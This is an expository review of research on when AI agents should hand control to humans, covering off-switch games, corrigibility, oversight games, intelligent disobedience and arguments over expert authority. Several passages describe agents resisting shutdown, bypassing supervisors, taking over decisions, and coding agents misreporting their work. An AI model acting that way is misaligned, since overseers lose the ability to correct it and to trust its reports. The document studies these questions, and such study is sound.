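A natural way to decide which agent to help first is to give each one a score. In *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021) did this for operators who help robots out of trouble. They computed an index for each robot from its own state, and the operators helped the robots with the highest indices. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of robots, and the results were close to optimal in simulations.

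Wang and colleagues prove that in their model no such score always picks the best question to answer. Their counterexample has an always-available human and up to three tasks:

- Task A costs 4 per period of delay, and the records hold its answer with probability 0.75.
- Task B costs 1 per period, with probability 0.10.
- Task C costs 0.5 per period, and only the human can answer it.

If A and B are the only tasks, the human should answer A first, because the expected cost is 6.10, against 6.14 for answering B first. Adding C reverses the order, with an expected cost of 7.36 for answering B first and 7.65 for answering A first. If the human starts with A, there is a 90 per cent chance that B's search fails and both B and C still need an answer. If the human starts with B, A's search will probably succeed and leave only C. Adding C doesn't change A or B, so a score based on each task alone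 can't give the right order in both cases.

An approximate ranking may still work well, but Wang and colleagues propose a policy that considers tasks in pairs. It computes the lowest possible penalty for each task with its own human and for each pair of tasks sharing one. The difference is the penalty added by sharing. For example, suppose two tasks have penalties of 4 and 1 per period of delay, and both need a manager who is available half the time. The less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so sharing adds a penalty of 2. The policy sums these added penalties to estimate the later penalty from each possible decision.

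They tested it on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each. Its average cost was 0.07 per cent above the optimum, and 18 to 31 per cent below that of three simple rules: always ask about the most urgent task, ask in random order, or search once and then ask. Most of that reduction came from weighing searching against asking for each task, since a policy that did this but ignored the queue for the human was only 1.24 per cent above the optimum. Coordination mattered more in larger simulated groups, where it reduced the cost by 12 per cent with 48 tasks.

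In a small case study, language-model agents chose suppliers for four purchases at a time, with ten groups of purchases in each of four settings. When the human was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the pairwise policy cost 11.2 per cent less than the policy that ignored the queue. The standard deviation across groups was 27 percentage points, so ten groups are too few for a reliable estimate of the saving, although the model had predicted a similar figure of 9.4 per cent. When the human was always available and searches were expensive, the two policies cost exactly the same.

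The agents made no mistakes in any of the 640 supplier choices, and a script that always gave the true answer stood in for the human. The model also assumes that the human answers every question correctly, no matter how many came before. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer whose reliability falls after 25 reviews. When the system escalated every action, 57 per cent of dangerous actions got through. When it escalated about two-thirds of actions, 42 per cent did. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people.

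The model also assumes that a question can wait indefinitely and that each minute of delay is equally bad, but some decisions have a deadline. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, treats escalations as a queue and counts them as ineffective if the expected wait exceeds the time in which the action can be reversed. Waits grow much faster than the number of questions. If each question takes Dana five minutes on average, the standard formula for a single operator gives an average wait of five minutes at six questions an hour and 25 minutes at ten. *SARC* requires the system to refuse the action when nobody can review it in time, which is a sensible default only if doing nothing is safe.

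### What each switch costs

Transfer-of-control strategies like those in the Electric Elves end once someone has made the decision. But a drive or a long coding project involves many decisions, so control can change hands many times. In *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020) add up three penalties at every step: one for the action's effects, one for having a particular party in control, and one for changing who is in control, which reflects the mental effort a handover demands of the human.

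Suppose the human would outscore the machine by 1 point per step, after allowing for the human's time, and each switch loses 4 points. Taking over and later handing back loses 8, so a takeover is worthwhile only if the human's advantage lasts more than eight steps. Who should decide the next step therefore depends partly on who decided the last one. The model leaves out the conflicts over control that occur in experiments, because a single policy assigns control.

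### When one error makes the next more likely

In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) add the agent's recent errors to the factors in the decision. They distinguish state errors, in which the agent gets a fact about the project wrong, from action errors, in which it tries something invalid. In one of the coding sessions they studied, an agent tried to read a script from the wrong location. Three minutes later it reported that a piece of setup was missing, although it had already inspected the code that contained it.

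Their model is a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later ones. The rate of errors of type *i* at time *t* is

λᵢ(*t*) = μᵢ(*e*) + Σⱼ ∫ φᵢⱼ(*t* − *s*, *e*) dNⱼ(*s*)

- **λᵢ(*t*)** is the expected number of errors of type *i* per unit of time.
- **μᵢ(*e*)** is the baseline rate, which applies even if nothing has gone wrong yet.
- **Nⱼ(*s*)** counts the errors of type *j* up to time *s*. The integral covers the time before *t*, so it simply adds one contribution for each past error.
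- **φᵢⱼ(*t* − *s*, *e*)** is the contribution of a type-*j* error that happened at time *s*. It shrinks as the error recedes into the past.
- ***e*** is the effort spent on checking, which lowers the rate. In the simulations it reduces only the contributions of past errors, not the baseline.

For example, suppose there is one type of error, with a baseline rate of 0.2 per hour. Each error adds 0.6 to the rate, and this added amount halves every hour. After errors one and two hours ago, the rate is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.65 per hour, more than three times the baseline. If checking halves the effect of past errors, the rate falls to about 0.43.

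Yan and colleagues tested whether error history improves predictions. They labelled errors in 163 sessions of GitHub's coding agent from five software projects, fitted the model to 85 sessions, and tested it on the other 78, which contained 52 errors. The model's log-likelihood for the timing of those errors was 10.0 higher (90 per cent interval 3.0 to 17.6) than that of a model with the same background information but no error history. This is equivalent to making each error about 21 per cent more likely under the model. When predicting both timing and type, the gain was 15.3 (6.1 to 25.2). In a second test, on 9,017 decisions from 950 benchmark runs, with 270 failures such as malformed commands, the gain was 4.2 per 1,000 decisions (1.9 to 7.0).

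The evidence from the coding sessions is fairly weak. Only eight of the 78 test sessions had more than one error, and the researchers had already explored the data and several versions of the model. On an earlier split with 26 test sessions and 20 errors, the gain for timing and type together was 5.8, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.5 to 14.4.

Better prediction also doesn't show that one error causes the next, because a hard task could cause both. Some experimental evidence does support a causal effect. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes are in the context, and that showing them only recent turns reduces the effect. But *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that the effect disappeared in those experiments when the models used their thinking mode.

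Errors also persist from one session to the next. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* and found that developers had a 52 per cent probability of correcting the agent if they had corrected it in the previous session on the same project, and 34 per cent otherwise. A new session usually starts with a fresh context, so a difficult project or faulty code left in the files is a more likely explanation than context carried over from the earlier session. If old errors cause new ones, a supervisor can lower the risk by correcting them, but if the task is too hard for the agent, someone else may need to take it over.

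Everything Yan and colleagues report about when to switch comes from simulation. They assumed that checking weakens the effect of past errors, and they chose the costs. A learning algorithm then decided how much to check and how readily to switch between autonomous work and human direction. On their combined score of project quality, risk and cost, where higher is better, it did as follows:

| Policy | AI in control at the start | Human in control at the start |
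|---|---|---|
| No switching | −98.1 | −96.0 |
| Learned, without the timing of recent errors | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Learned, with the timing of recent errors | −93.6 | −94.7 |

The human was in control for longer when simulated errors had a stronger effect on later errors. When the AI started in control, the human's share of the time rose from 0.9 per cent with this effect at half its standard strength to 73.6 per cent at one and a half times that strength. Raising the penalty for each switch from half to double its standard value favoured whoever started in control. The human's share rose from 58 to 82 per cent if the human started, but fell slightly, from 45 to 43 per cent, if the AI did. The supervisor in this model sets how likely a switch is but not exactly when it happens, so the model doesn't cover emergency stops.

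### Triggers based on the present case or on recent history

The shared-attention model bases a transfer on the current situation, such as how many searches have failed and who else is waiting. A confidence threshold and the 80-degree rule also depend on the current situation. The error-clustering model adds the agent's recent record. Suppose one of Dana's robots has misread two shelf labels in ten minutes and now reads a third with 98 per cent confidence. A confidence threshold would leave the robot in control, but a trigger based on recent history would put Dana in charge of its routes for a while, even if the third reading is right.

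The history-based trigger depends less on the robot's estimate of its own competence, which helps if the robot is overconfident. It can also guide when to hand control back, because the effect of old errors fades. But it gives no warning of a first error, and 29 of the 52 errors in the coding test were the first in their session. If a single mistake could do serious harm, a team also needs a trigger based on the present case.

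A history-based trigger works only if someone notices the errors. Yan and colleagues assume that the supervisor learns of each error in time, but acknowledge that errors could build up during a delay. Tang and colleagues found that agents misreported the state of their own work in 23 per cent of the 16,118 episodes in which developers had to correct them or object. Among the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent corrected itself without prompting in only 3 per cent. These figures exclude errors that no developer noticed. If the record depends on the agent's own reports, an agent that wrongly reports success will appear reliable and keep control.

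## Game-theory models of an agent that judges its own competence

An agent that overrates itself does less damage if people can still stop it. Models that assign each decision to the better decision-maker assume that the agent will hand over any decision assigned to the human. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, can test this assumption with models in which the agent is able to resist.

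Nate Soares and colleagues gave corrigibility a strict definition in 2015, which Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates as five conditions. A corrigible agent:

- shuts down when people ask it to;
- does nothing to stop people from pressing the shutdown button;
- does not try to press the button itself or get someone else to press it;
- builds only sub-agents and successors that also obey shutdown commands;
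- otherwise pursues its ordinary goal.

An agent that switched itself off at the first opportunity would never resist shutdown, but it would be useless, so the definition also rules out self-shutdown. Ordinary goals can make an agent resist being switched off. A robot whose only goal is to deliver drums can't deliver them once it is off, so it has a reason to disable the switch even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

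### The off-switch game

Soares and colleagues tried to change the agent's goals so that it would accept shutdown, but at best they could make it indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for an agent with a positive reason to leave the switch alone. In their game, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering an action worth *U* to the human, who knows *U*. The robot moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

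| Robot's move | Human chooses "off" | Human chooses "go ahead" |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | *U* |
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The incentive to defer, Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus that of the robot's best alternative:

Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Here E is the expected value under the robot's beliefs, and π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*.

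Theorem 1 covers a human who allows every good action and stops every bad one. In that case the incentive is

Δ = min( P(*U* > 0) × E[*U* | *U* > 0], P(*U* < 0) × E[−*U* | *U* < 0] )

The incentive to defer is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out good or bad. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 9 − 5 = 4. A perfect human would allow the action only if it was good, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The incentive to defer is therefore 5, the expected harm that the human prevents, even though the robot is 90 per cent sure that the action is good.

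Waiting is better for the robot only if the human's choice depends on *U*. If the human pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 2, and the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a switch to lightning, which can also turn a robot off but gives no information about whether its plan was good.

### Humans who make mistakes

Real supervisors sometimes stop good actions and allow bad ones. If the human errs at rate *e* in both directions, waiting is worth

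9(1 − *e*) − 5*e* = 9 − 14*e*

This is more than 4 as long as *e* is below about 36 per cent. Beyond that point, the robot should act without asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it is supposed to do, and the toddler can't tell good driving from bad, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They also prove, more generally, that a robot that is certain of *U* should wait only if the human never errs. Such a robot therefore has no reason to defer to a person who sometimes errs, even if its certainty is unjustified.

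Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any pattern of human error and any beliefs about *U*. They show that the robot's best move depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the human judges correctly in each of those two cases. If the human blocks a share *f* of good actions and misses a share *m* of bad ones, waiting in the example is worth

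9(1 − *f*) − 5*m*

A supervisor who catches every harmful action can block more than half of the good ones and still be worth consulting. One who never blocks a good action is worth consulting even if she catches few harmful ones, provided that asking carries no penalty. If she approves everything, waiting for her is worth 4, the same as acting without her, so the robot has no reason to bypass her even though she prevents no harm.

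Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more optimistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human allows an action with probability

π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β))

where a larger β means more random choices. With β = 10, the human allows the +10 action 73 per cent of the time and the −50 action less than 1 per cent of the time. Waiting is then worth about 6.5, although the human wrongly blocks a quarter of the good actions. This model suits someone who can see what is at stake. It doesn't suit Dana, who doesn't know about the hot rack.

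### What overconfidence does to the incentive

The robot calculates Δ from its own beliefs, so the theorem doesn't protect against errors in those beliefs. Suppose an overconfident robot puts the chance of the bad outcome at 1 per cent when the true figure is 10 per cent. It values acting at 9.9 − 0.5 = 9.4 and deferring at 9.9 − 10.4*e*. It therefore stops deferring once the human's error rate *e* passes about 5 per cent, when it should keep deferring up to about 36 per cent. If the error rate is 20 per cent, the robot acts and gets 4 on average, which is 2.2 less than the 6.2 it would have got by deferring.

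The table compares it with a calibrated agent and with one that puts the risk of the bad outcome at 30 per cent. The figures are expected values based on the real 10 per cent risk.

| Human's error rate | Calibrated agent | Overconfident agent | Underconfident agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0 (defers) | 9.0 (defers) | 9.0 (defers) |
| 5% | 8.3 (defers) | 4.0 (acts) | 8.3 (defers) |
| 20% | 6.2 (defers) | 4.0 (acts) | 6.2 (defers) |
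| 40% | 4.0 (acts) | 4.0 (acts) | 0 (switches itself off) |

An overconfident agent loses most when the supervisor is good but not perfect. If she errs 5 per cent of the time, the agent loses 4.3 points, because it bypasses someone who would have caught almost every harmful action. With a poor supervisor it loses nothing, because acting was the right choice anyway. In this example, underconfidence does no harm until the supervisor is so unreliable that the agent trusts neither her nor itself.

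The agent can also misjudge the human. If it knows its own risks exactly but thinks the human errs 40 per cent of the time when the true rate is 10 per cent, it acts and gets 4 instead of 7.6.

Designers could strengthen an agent's incentive to wait by making it very unsure of itself, but too much doubt would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this tradeoff in a version of the game where the robot receives a noisy signal of what the human wants. The robot was most valuable to the human when its uncertainty matched the real quality of its information, and the loss from excess doubt was greater when it had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective, so the argument from uncertainty depends on the agent already being calibrated.

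### Robots that decide whether an order is a mistake

In the off-switch game, the robot proposes an action and the human decides whether to approve it. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) reverse these roles in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, where the human gives an order at each step and the robot decides whether to follow it. The robot doesn't know what the human values but can learn about it from the orders. Milli and colleagues measure the robot's autonomy advantage, which is how much more it achieves for the human than a robot that always obeys.

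If the robot's model of the human is correct, the best policy does at least as well on average as blind obedience, and the two are the same only if the human never errs. As the robot learns, it gradually stops following mistaken orders, until it obeys only when the order is the best available. The less reliable the human is, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but it also learns more slowly because the orders are poorer evidence of what the human wants.

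A robot can misjudge when to obey if its model leaves out something the human cares about. Suppose Dana keeps robots out of aisle 9 because a repair crew is working there, but the robot's model includes only distance and heat. Her orders then look like mistakes, and each one makes the robot more confident in overruling her. In simulations with ten relevant features, robots that lacked some of them disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with extra, irrelevant features erred towards obedience but still eventually reached the maximum advantage.

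Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is incomplete. A robot that uses maximum likelihood, a standard method, picks the preferences that would make the human's orders most probable. It should almost always agree with the first order it receives, because some set of preferences will usually explain a single order. The robot can therefore obey for a trial period, treat each order as if it were the first, and count how many it would have followed. If it would have refused many of them, its model is probably incomplete, and it should go on obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing from the model, and just as well when none were.

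This partly addresses the overconfidence problem, because it checks the robot's judgement against evidence instead of relying on the robot's stated confidence. But the simulated human's errors followed a known formula, and a real person's order can be hard to explain for many reasons. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

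### Costs, conflicting payoffs and private information

The original game also assumes that asking has no drawbacks, that the human and the robot want exactly the same thing, and that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) reviews work that drops some of these assumptions, then drops the third.

They credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the main results hold only if feedback carries no penalty. In the example with a perfect human, a calibrated agent will ask as long as the penalty for asking is below 5 points. The agent that puts the risk at 1 per cent will ask only if the penalty is below 0.5 points, so even a brief interruption can make it act alone.

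Carey (2018) relaxed the assumption of identical payoffs. Suppose a programming error makes the agent in the example count the −50 outcome as +1. Acting is then worth 9.1 to the agent and deferring to a human who is never wrong is worth 9, so the agent acts. More doubt about which outcome will occur wouldn't make it defer, because it prefers either one to being switched off. To defer, it would need to doubt the values it assigns to the outcomes.

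Garber and colleagues keep the shared payoffs and the rational human but give each side private information. In their main example, a human wants to delete some files and knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. The AI assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

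| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an expected payoff of 1. The expected payoff rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The assistant accepts a small loss on version 2.0 in return for the gain on version 1.0. A well-meaning agent can therefore have a reason to bypass a rational human even when its beliefs are correct.

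If the human knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer, and if the assistant knows everything the human knows, it never needs to. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three software versions, the assistant always asks when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If the human sees the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking. The human can then infer from a request that the code is of the other type, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

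Communication can solve the problem if the assistant can pass on everything it knows. In the first example, an assistant that reports the code type and leaves the decision to the human gets an expected payoff of 2, more than under either of the other plans. This supports sending Dana the thermal image before taking over her routing. But Garber and colleagues construct games with limited communication in which one extra message changes the assistant's best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring.

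They don't know how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. Still, their results cast doubt on the hope of making an agent defer just by giving the supervisor more data. The better policy in the file example also requires both sides to know the payoffs and probabilities, and an assistant that overestimated how well it understood the code would run harmful programs without asking.

### Ranking deference above the task

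Nayebi's reply to these problems is to make the agent value deference for its own sake. The agent has five values, in order of priority:

1. waiting for human approval;
2. keeping the off switch usable;
3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding actions with large or irreversible side effects;
5. doing the task well.

Each value has a weight, and the agent maximises the weighted total. The weights have to be far enough apart that no gain on the lower-weighted values can make up for acting without approval. Suppose deference has a weight of 2.5 and scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting. Acting instead of waiting then loses 5 points. If the task is worth between −50 and +50 and has a weight of 0.01, the agent can gain at most 1 point on the task, however sure it is of success.

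Nayebi proves that, in a single round of the game with private information, such an agent following any optimal policy waits for approval whenever it can, leaves the switch working and tells the truth. This holds regardless of what each side knows or how often the human errs. In the earlier example, an agent with ranked values would defer to a human with a 20 per cent error rate and get 6.2, even if it put the risk at 1 per cent.

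However, the agent also waits when the human is a poor judge. At a 50 per cent error rate, waiting is worth 2 and acting is worth 4, and in the toddler's car the agent would ask the toddler. Nayebi shows that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent, so a corrigible agent can still do harm. To prove that the agent is beneficial on average, Nayebi has to assume that a vigilant human switches it off whenever its action looks worse than shutdown, and that switching it off does no harm by default. An agent that asks about everything will also quickly use up its supervisor's attention.

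Developers would have to train the five values into a real agent, and training is imperfect. In the single-round case, Nayebi bounds the probability of a failure by a multiple of the errors in the learned values and in the agent's planning. A further theorem extends the guarantee to many rounds and to sub-agents that inherit the same values, but only under very restrictive conditions. The margin protecting the fourth value has to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the highest possible score for one round, where γ is the weight the agent gives to the next round relative to the present one. That margin can't be larger than the fourth value's own weight, and the highest score is more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below one-ninth. An agent that discounts the future so heavily would be of little use for long tasks, where people most need the guarantee.

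Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. This matters if an attacker has changed the agent's values. Developers can feasibly check for violations within a limited number of steps, but they can't rule out later ones.

### Learning when to ask

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) instead model an agent that learns from experience when to ask. At each step, a fixed AI system proposes an action. A control layer added to it chooses "play" or "ask", and the human simultaneously chooses "trust" or "oversee". The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Overman and Bayati deliberately give the human no way to override "play", so that they can study what would make an agent ask voluntarily.

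Their main theorem states that if the agent gains by switching from asking to playing in some situation, the human can't lose by it. The proof requires the game to have a potential function, a common score Φ that changes by as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes policy. When the agent gains by playing, Φ therefore rises by the same amount, and the human's payoff changes by that amount plus any change in a private term that depends on the agent's policy. The proof also requires that this private term not fall when the agent asks less often, which rules out a human who benefits from the questions themselves.

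The simplest way to satisfy both conditions is to give the human and the agent the same reward, but that makes the theorem trivial, because any change that benefits one also benefits the other. The guarantee also weakens quickly if the rewards differ. If each side's reward differs from a common reward by up to 0.1 per step, and each step counts 99 per cent as much as the one before, the human could lose up to 40 points from a change that benefits the agent.

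Overman and Bayati also prove that, when a shared reward penalises unsafe actions, questions and oversight, some pair of policies is safe and uses the least oversight of all safe pairs. The proof assumes that a safe pair exists and that someone has specified which actions are unsafe. Specifying them is much of the difficulty in aisle 7.

A test of the approach used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant uses tools, such as giving guests access to a smart lock without clear instructions about which guests or for how long. One copy of a language model with about 30 billion parameters learned the role of the agent, and another learned the role of the human. Both trained on 114 scenarios and were tested on the other 30. On average, the agent asked in 99.4 per cent of risky situations and 3.9 per cent of safe ones. The simulated human oversaw 99.8 per cent of the risky situations and 2.7 per cent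 of the safe ones.

The agent learned this from penalties for unsafe actions, so it didn't need to state its doubts correctly. But the researchers had labelled the risks in advance, and oversight always led to a safe result when the agent asked for it. The test shows that two models can learn to coordinate, but not that a person would catch the agent's errors. In a situation unlike those in its training, the agent could wrongly treat a risky step as safe, and the human would then have no way to intervene.

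### Refusing an order and taking over

Corrigibility seems to conflict with intelligent disobedience, since a guide dog that won't step into the road is resisting its handler. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models this case. A leader proposes actions, and a better-informed follower either obeys or disobeys. The leader can tell which actions reach the goal but not which of the others are harmful. The follower can tell all three kinds apart. If the follower disobeys, nothing changes, and the leader proposes another action.

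In Hornig and Mirsky's model, the leader gets +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for coming to harm. The follower gets +1 for blocking a harmful action and −1 for blocking a harmless one. They conclude that the follower should obey every harmless order and refuse every harmful one, and that the pair will then reach the goal if a safe path exists. The follower needs no reward for reaching the goal, so a designer could build a follower that specialises in safety and knows nothing about the leader's destination.

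Hornig and Mirsky describe "safety traps", groups of situations with no safe way to the goal, where the leader keeps making proposals and the follower keeps blocking the harmful ones. The payoffs give the follower a point for each block, so it prefers a trap to reaching the goal. If a goal-reaching action is available, the leader can avoid the trap by insisting on that action until the follower obeys. A designer would still be wise not to reward an agent for every danger it averts.

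The follower in this game cannot take over. Mirsky's earlier scale of disobedience separates refusing from taking over. A guide dog that refuses to cross is at level 2, while one that pulls its handler around an obstacle is at level 3, because it briefly takes full control of the route. An artificial agent at level 3 would work out when it can outperform the human and take over for a limited time.

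An agent may have good reason to refuse an order but not to take over the decision, because taking over requires it to know more. It can refuse if it knows that the ordered action is worse than doing nothing, but to take over it has to know that its own choice is better than what the human would do after hearing the objection. Suppose the robot is right that the drums mustn't pass the hot rack. It could reroute them through aisle 9, which is worth +8 if the aisle is open and −30 if a repair crew is working there. If the robot thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a crew, rerouting is worth 5.6 − 9 = −3.4, which is worse than standing still. Dana knows whether the crew is there, so if the robot refuses and tells her about the rack, she will use aisle 9 when it is open and hold the drums when it isn't. That is worth 5.6, before subtracting any loss from waiting.

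Taking over is reasonable when standing still is dangerous and the human can't answer in time. If the drums are already beside the rack and leaving them there is worth −20, the robot should move them through aisle 9 despite the risk, unless Dana can reply soon. This decision depends on estimates of the danger, the alternative route and Dana's response, any of which an overconfident robot could get wrong. A mistaken refusal usually causes some delay before the human can try something else, but after a mistaken takeover the human may first have to regain control.

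An order to stop is a special case because an agent that disobeys it keeps acting. In the off-switch game, that move bypasses the human. In Hornig and Mirsky's game, by contrast, disobeying always leaves things as they are, so their results support an agent that declines to act. A robot can refuse to carry drums past the rack and still be corrigible, as long as it lets Dana halt it, switch it off or send another robot.

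Mirsky recognises that the ability to disobey is a risk. Users already get language models to ignore safety rules by presenting harmful requests as fiction, and someone could similarly persuade an agent that its safeguards are an order worth disobeying. Mirsky therefore proposes studying disobedience first in settings where the agent and the human share goals and the agent has clearly defined limits. A surgical robot might act on its own in an emergency, but this takeover would be pre-authorised, because the robot's developers would set the threshold for it under existing regulations.

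## Arguments over whether greater competence justifies authority

The models above calculate when a transfer of control would improve the expected result. Whether a better expected result gives an agent the right to decide is a moral question, and philosophers argued about it long before anyone built such agents. Applied to aisle 7, the argument for expertise-based authority runs as follows:

1. The team exists to make good decisions.
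2. The robot decides cases of this kind better than Dana does.
3. Whoever decides a case better should have authority over it.
4. So the robot should have authority over this case.

People often leave the third premise unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's, and answers that authority should be a service to the people under it. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out the two main conditions of this view. First, people must be likely to act better on the reasons that already apply to them by accepting the authority's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Second, acting well on the matter must be more important than deciding it for oneself.

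Dana already has a reason to keep solvent away from a hot battery rack. The first condition holds if she would do this more reliably by following the robot's routing than by watching her screens. The second is easy to meet because people gain little from choosing an aisle themselves, though it would be much harder to meet for choosing a spouse.

*Authority and Expertise* (Viehoff, 2016) gives an example of such authority. A passenger has a heart attack on a plane, and a doctor on board can't perform the resuscitation but can tell another passenger how to do it. That passenger should follow the doctor's instructions because the doctor gave them. The doctor needs no moral expertise, because the passenger already had a duty to help. The robot's authority would be similarly narrow. The robot may be best at determining how to keep the drums from catching fire, but its thermal sensor doesn't help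 it judge how much fire risk is worth accepting to load a lorry on time.

Viehoff counts better access to information as expertise, so the robot qualifies as an expert. But it may lose this advantage by sending Dana the thermal image, so the service argument supports a takeover only while she can't take in the information and act on it.

### Estlund's objection

The political philosopher David Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, accepts that political decisions can be better or worse and that certain people are better at telling which are which, but he denies that this knowledge gives them authority. He calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy" and replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians illustrates the point with a dietitian, who may know better than her relatives what they should eat but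 isn't in charge of their meals as a result.

Estlund argues that a justification for political power must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view among the people subject to it. Even if the pope knows God's will, that doesn't permit anyone to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund rejects giving economists or graduates more political power on the same grounds. Some citizens could reasonably doubt that such people would rule better, and the proposal fails even if those doubts are mistaken. The economist Bryan Caplan replies, in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". Caplan also suspects that the test of general acceptability comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it.

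The objection is weaker in a warehouse, because Dana's crew took their jobs voluntarily and all want to avoid a fire, whereas most citizens never agreed to their government and disagree deeply about what it should do. But knowing more still doesn't by itself give the robot the right to act on its knowledge. In a firm, that right usually comes from an appointment or a rule.

Estlund compares political authority to a jury's. A verdict binds people even when it is wrong, because the trial procedure tends to reach the truth and people can publicly recognise that it does. Within limits, a jailer acts wrongly if he frees prisoners he privately believes are innocent. By the same reasoning, if the warehouse has a sensible procedure for allocating decisions, Dana's order keeps its authority even when the robot thinks the order is mistaken. But a procedure that regularly gave decisions to people who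 couldn't see the problem would lose much of its claim to obedience.

Expertise can also matter without being the source of the duty to obey. Viehoff separates obeying people because they are experts from appointing experts to posts that have authority for some other reason, such as the need for one person to coordinate traffic. Everyone benefits when a more competent person holds such a post, but only those making the appointment need to be able to recognize that competence. A firm could therefore assign aisle routing to robots because they are good at it, without asking every worker to verify this. Viehoff adds that designers of long-lasting rules should be cautious, because different abilities may matter later.

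### Consent given beforehand

According to Estlund, a doctor's right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from medical knowledge. A pre-authorised takeover seems to have the same basis. If Dana agreed that the robots would route traffic when the temperature is above 80 degrees, her agreement gave them the authority to do so.

Estlund argues that agreement under threat has no moral effect and that nobody can consent without realising it. Dana therefore hasn't consented to a rule in a manual she never read, and benefiting from the robots' work isn't consent either. The site manager's agreement may be enough, because the manager gave her the routing job. But neither Dana nor the manager can consent for a visiting repair crew whom the robots might put at risk.

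Consent also provides a weaker justification as the rule gets vaguer. If Dana agrees that the robot may take over whenever it predicts that it will do better, her consent provides the authority that the third premise couldn't, but the second premise still depends on the robot's own estimate of its ability.

Estlund argues that even when nobody has agreed to anything beforehand, a refusal to accept someone's authority can be void if refusing is morally wrong. Suppose a friend who has helped you a lot asks you to clean a garage under their direction. If it would be wrong to refuse, you can't escape the duty to follow their directions by refusing. Estlund calls this "normative consent". It creates only a duty to obey, and doesn't permit force or the use of someone's property. If you wrongly refuse to lend your car, the other person still may not take it. So Dana may have a duty to follow the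 robot's warning even though she never accepted its authority, but the robot would need another justification for locking her out of the routing system, such as immediate danger to people.

### Who answers for a decision the agent took

If the robot takes the routing from Dana and the drums catch fire anyway, someone should have to answer for it. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. The idea of meaningful human control, which came out of the debate over autonomous weapons, is meant to prevent such gaps. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, since that person may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions:

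- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the relevant facts. If those reasons or facts had been different, it would have behaved differently.
- **Tracing:** people can trace the outcome back to at least one human, in design or in use, who properly understood what the system could do and their own responsibility for it.

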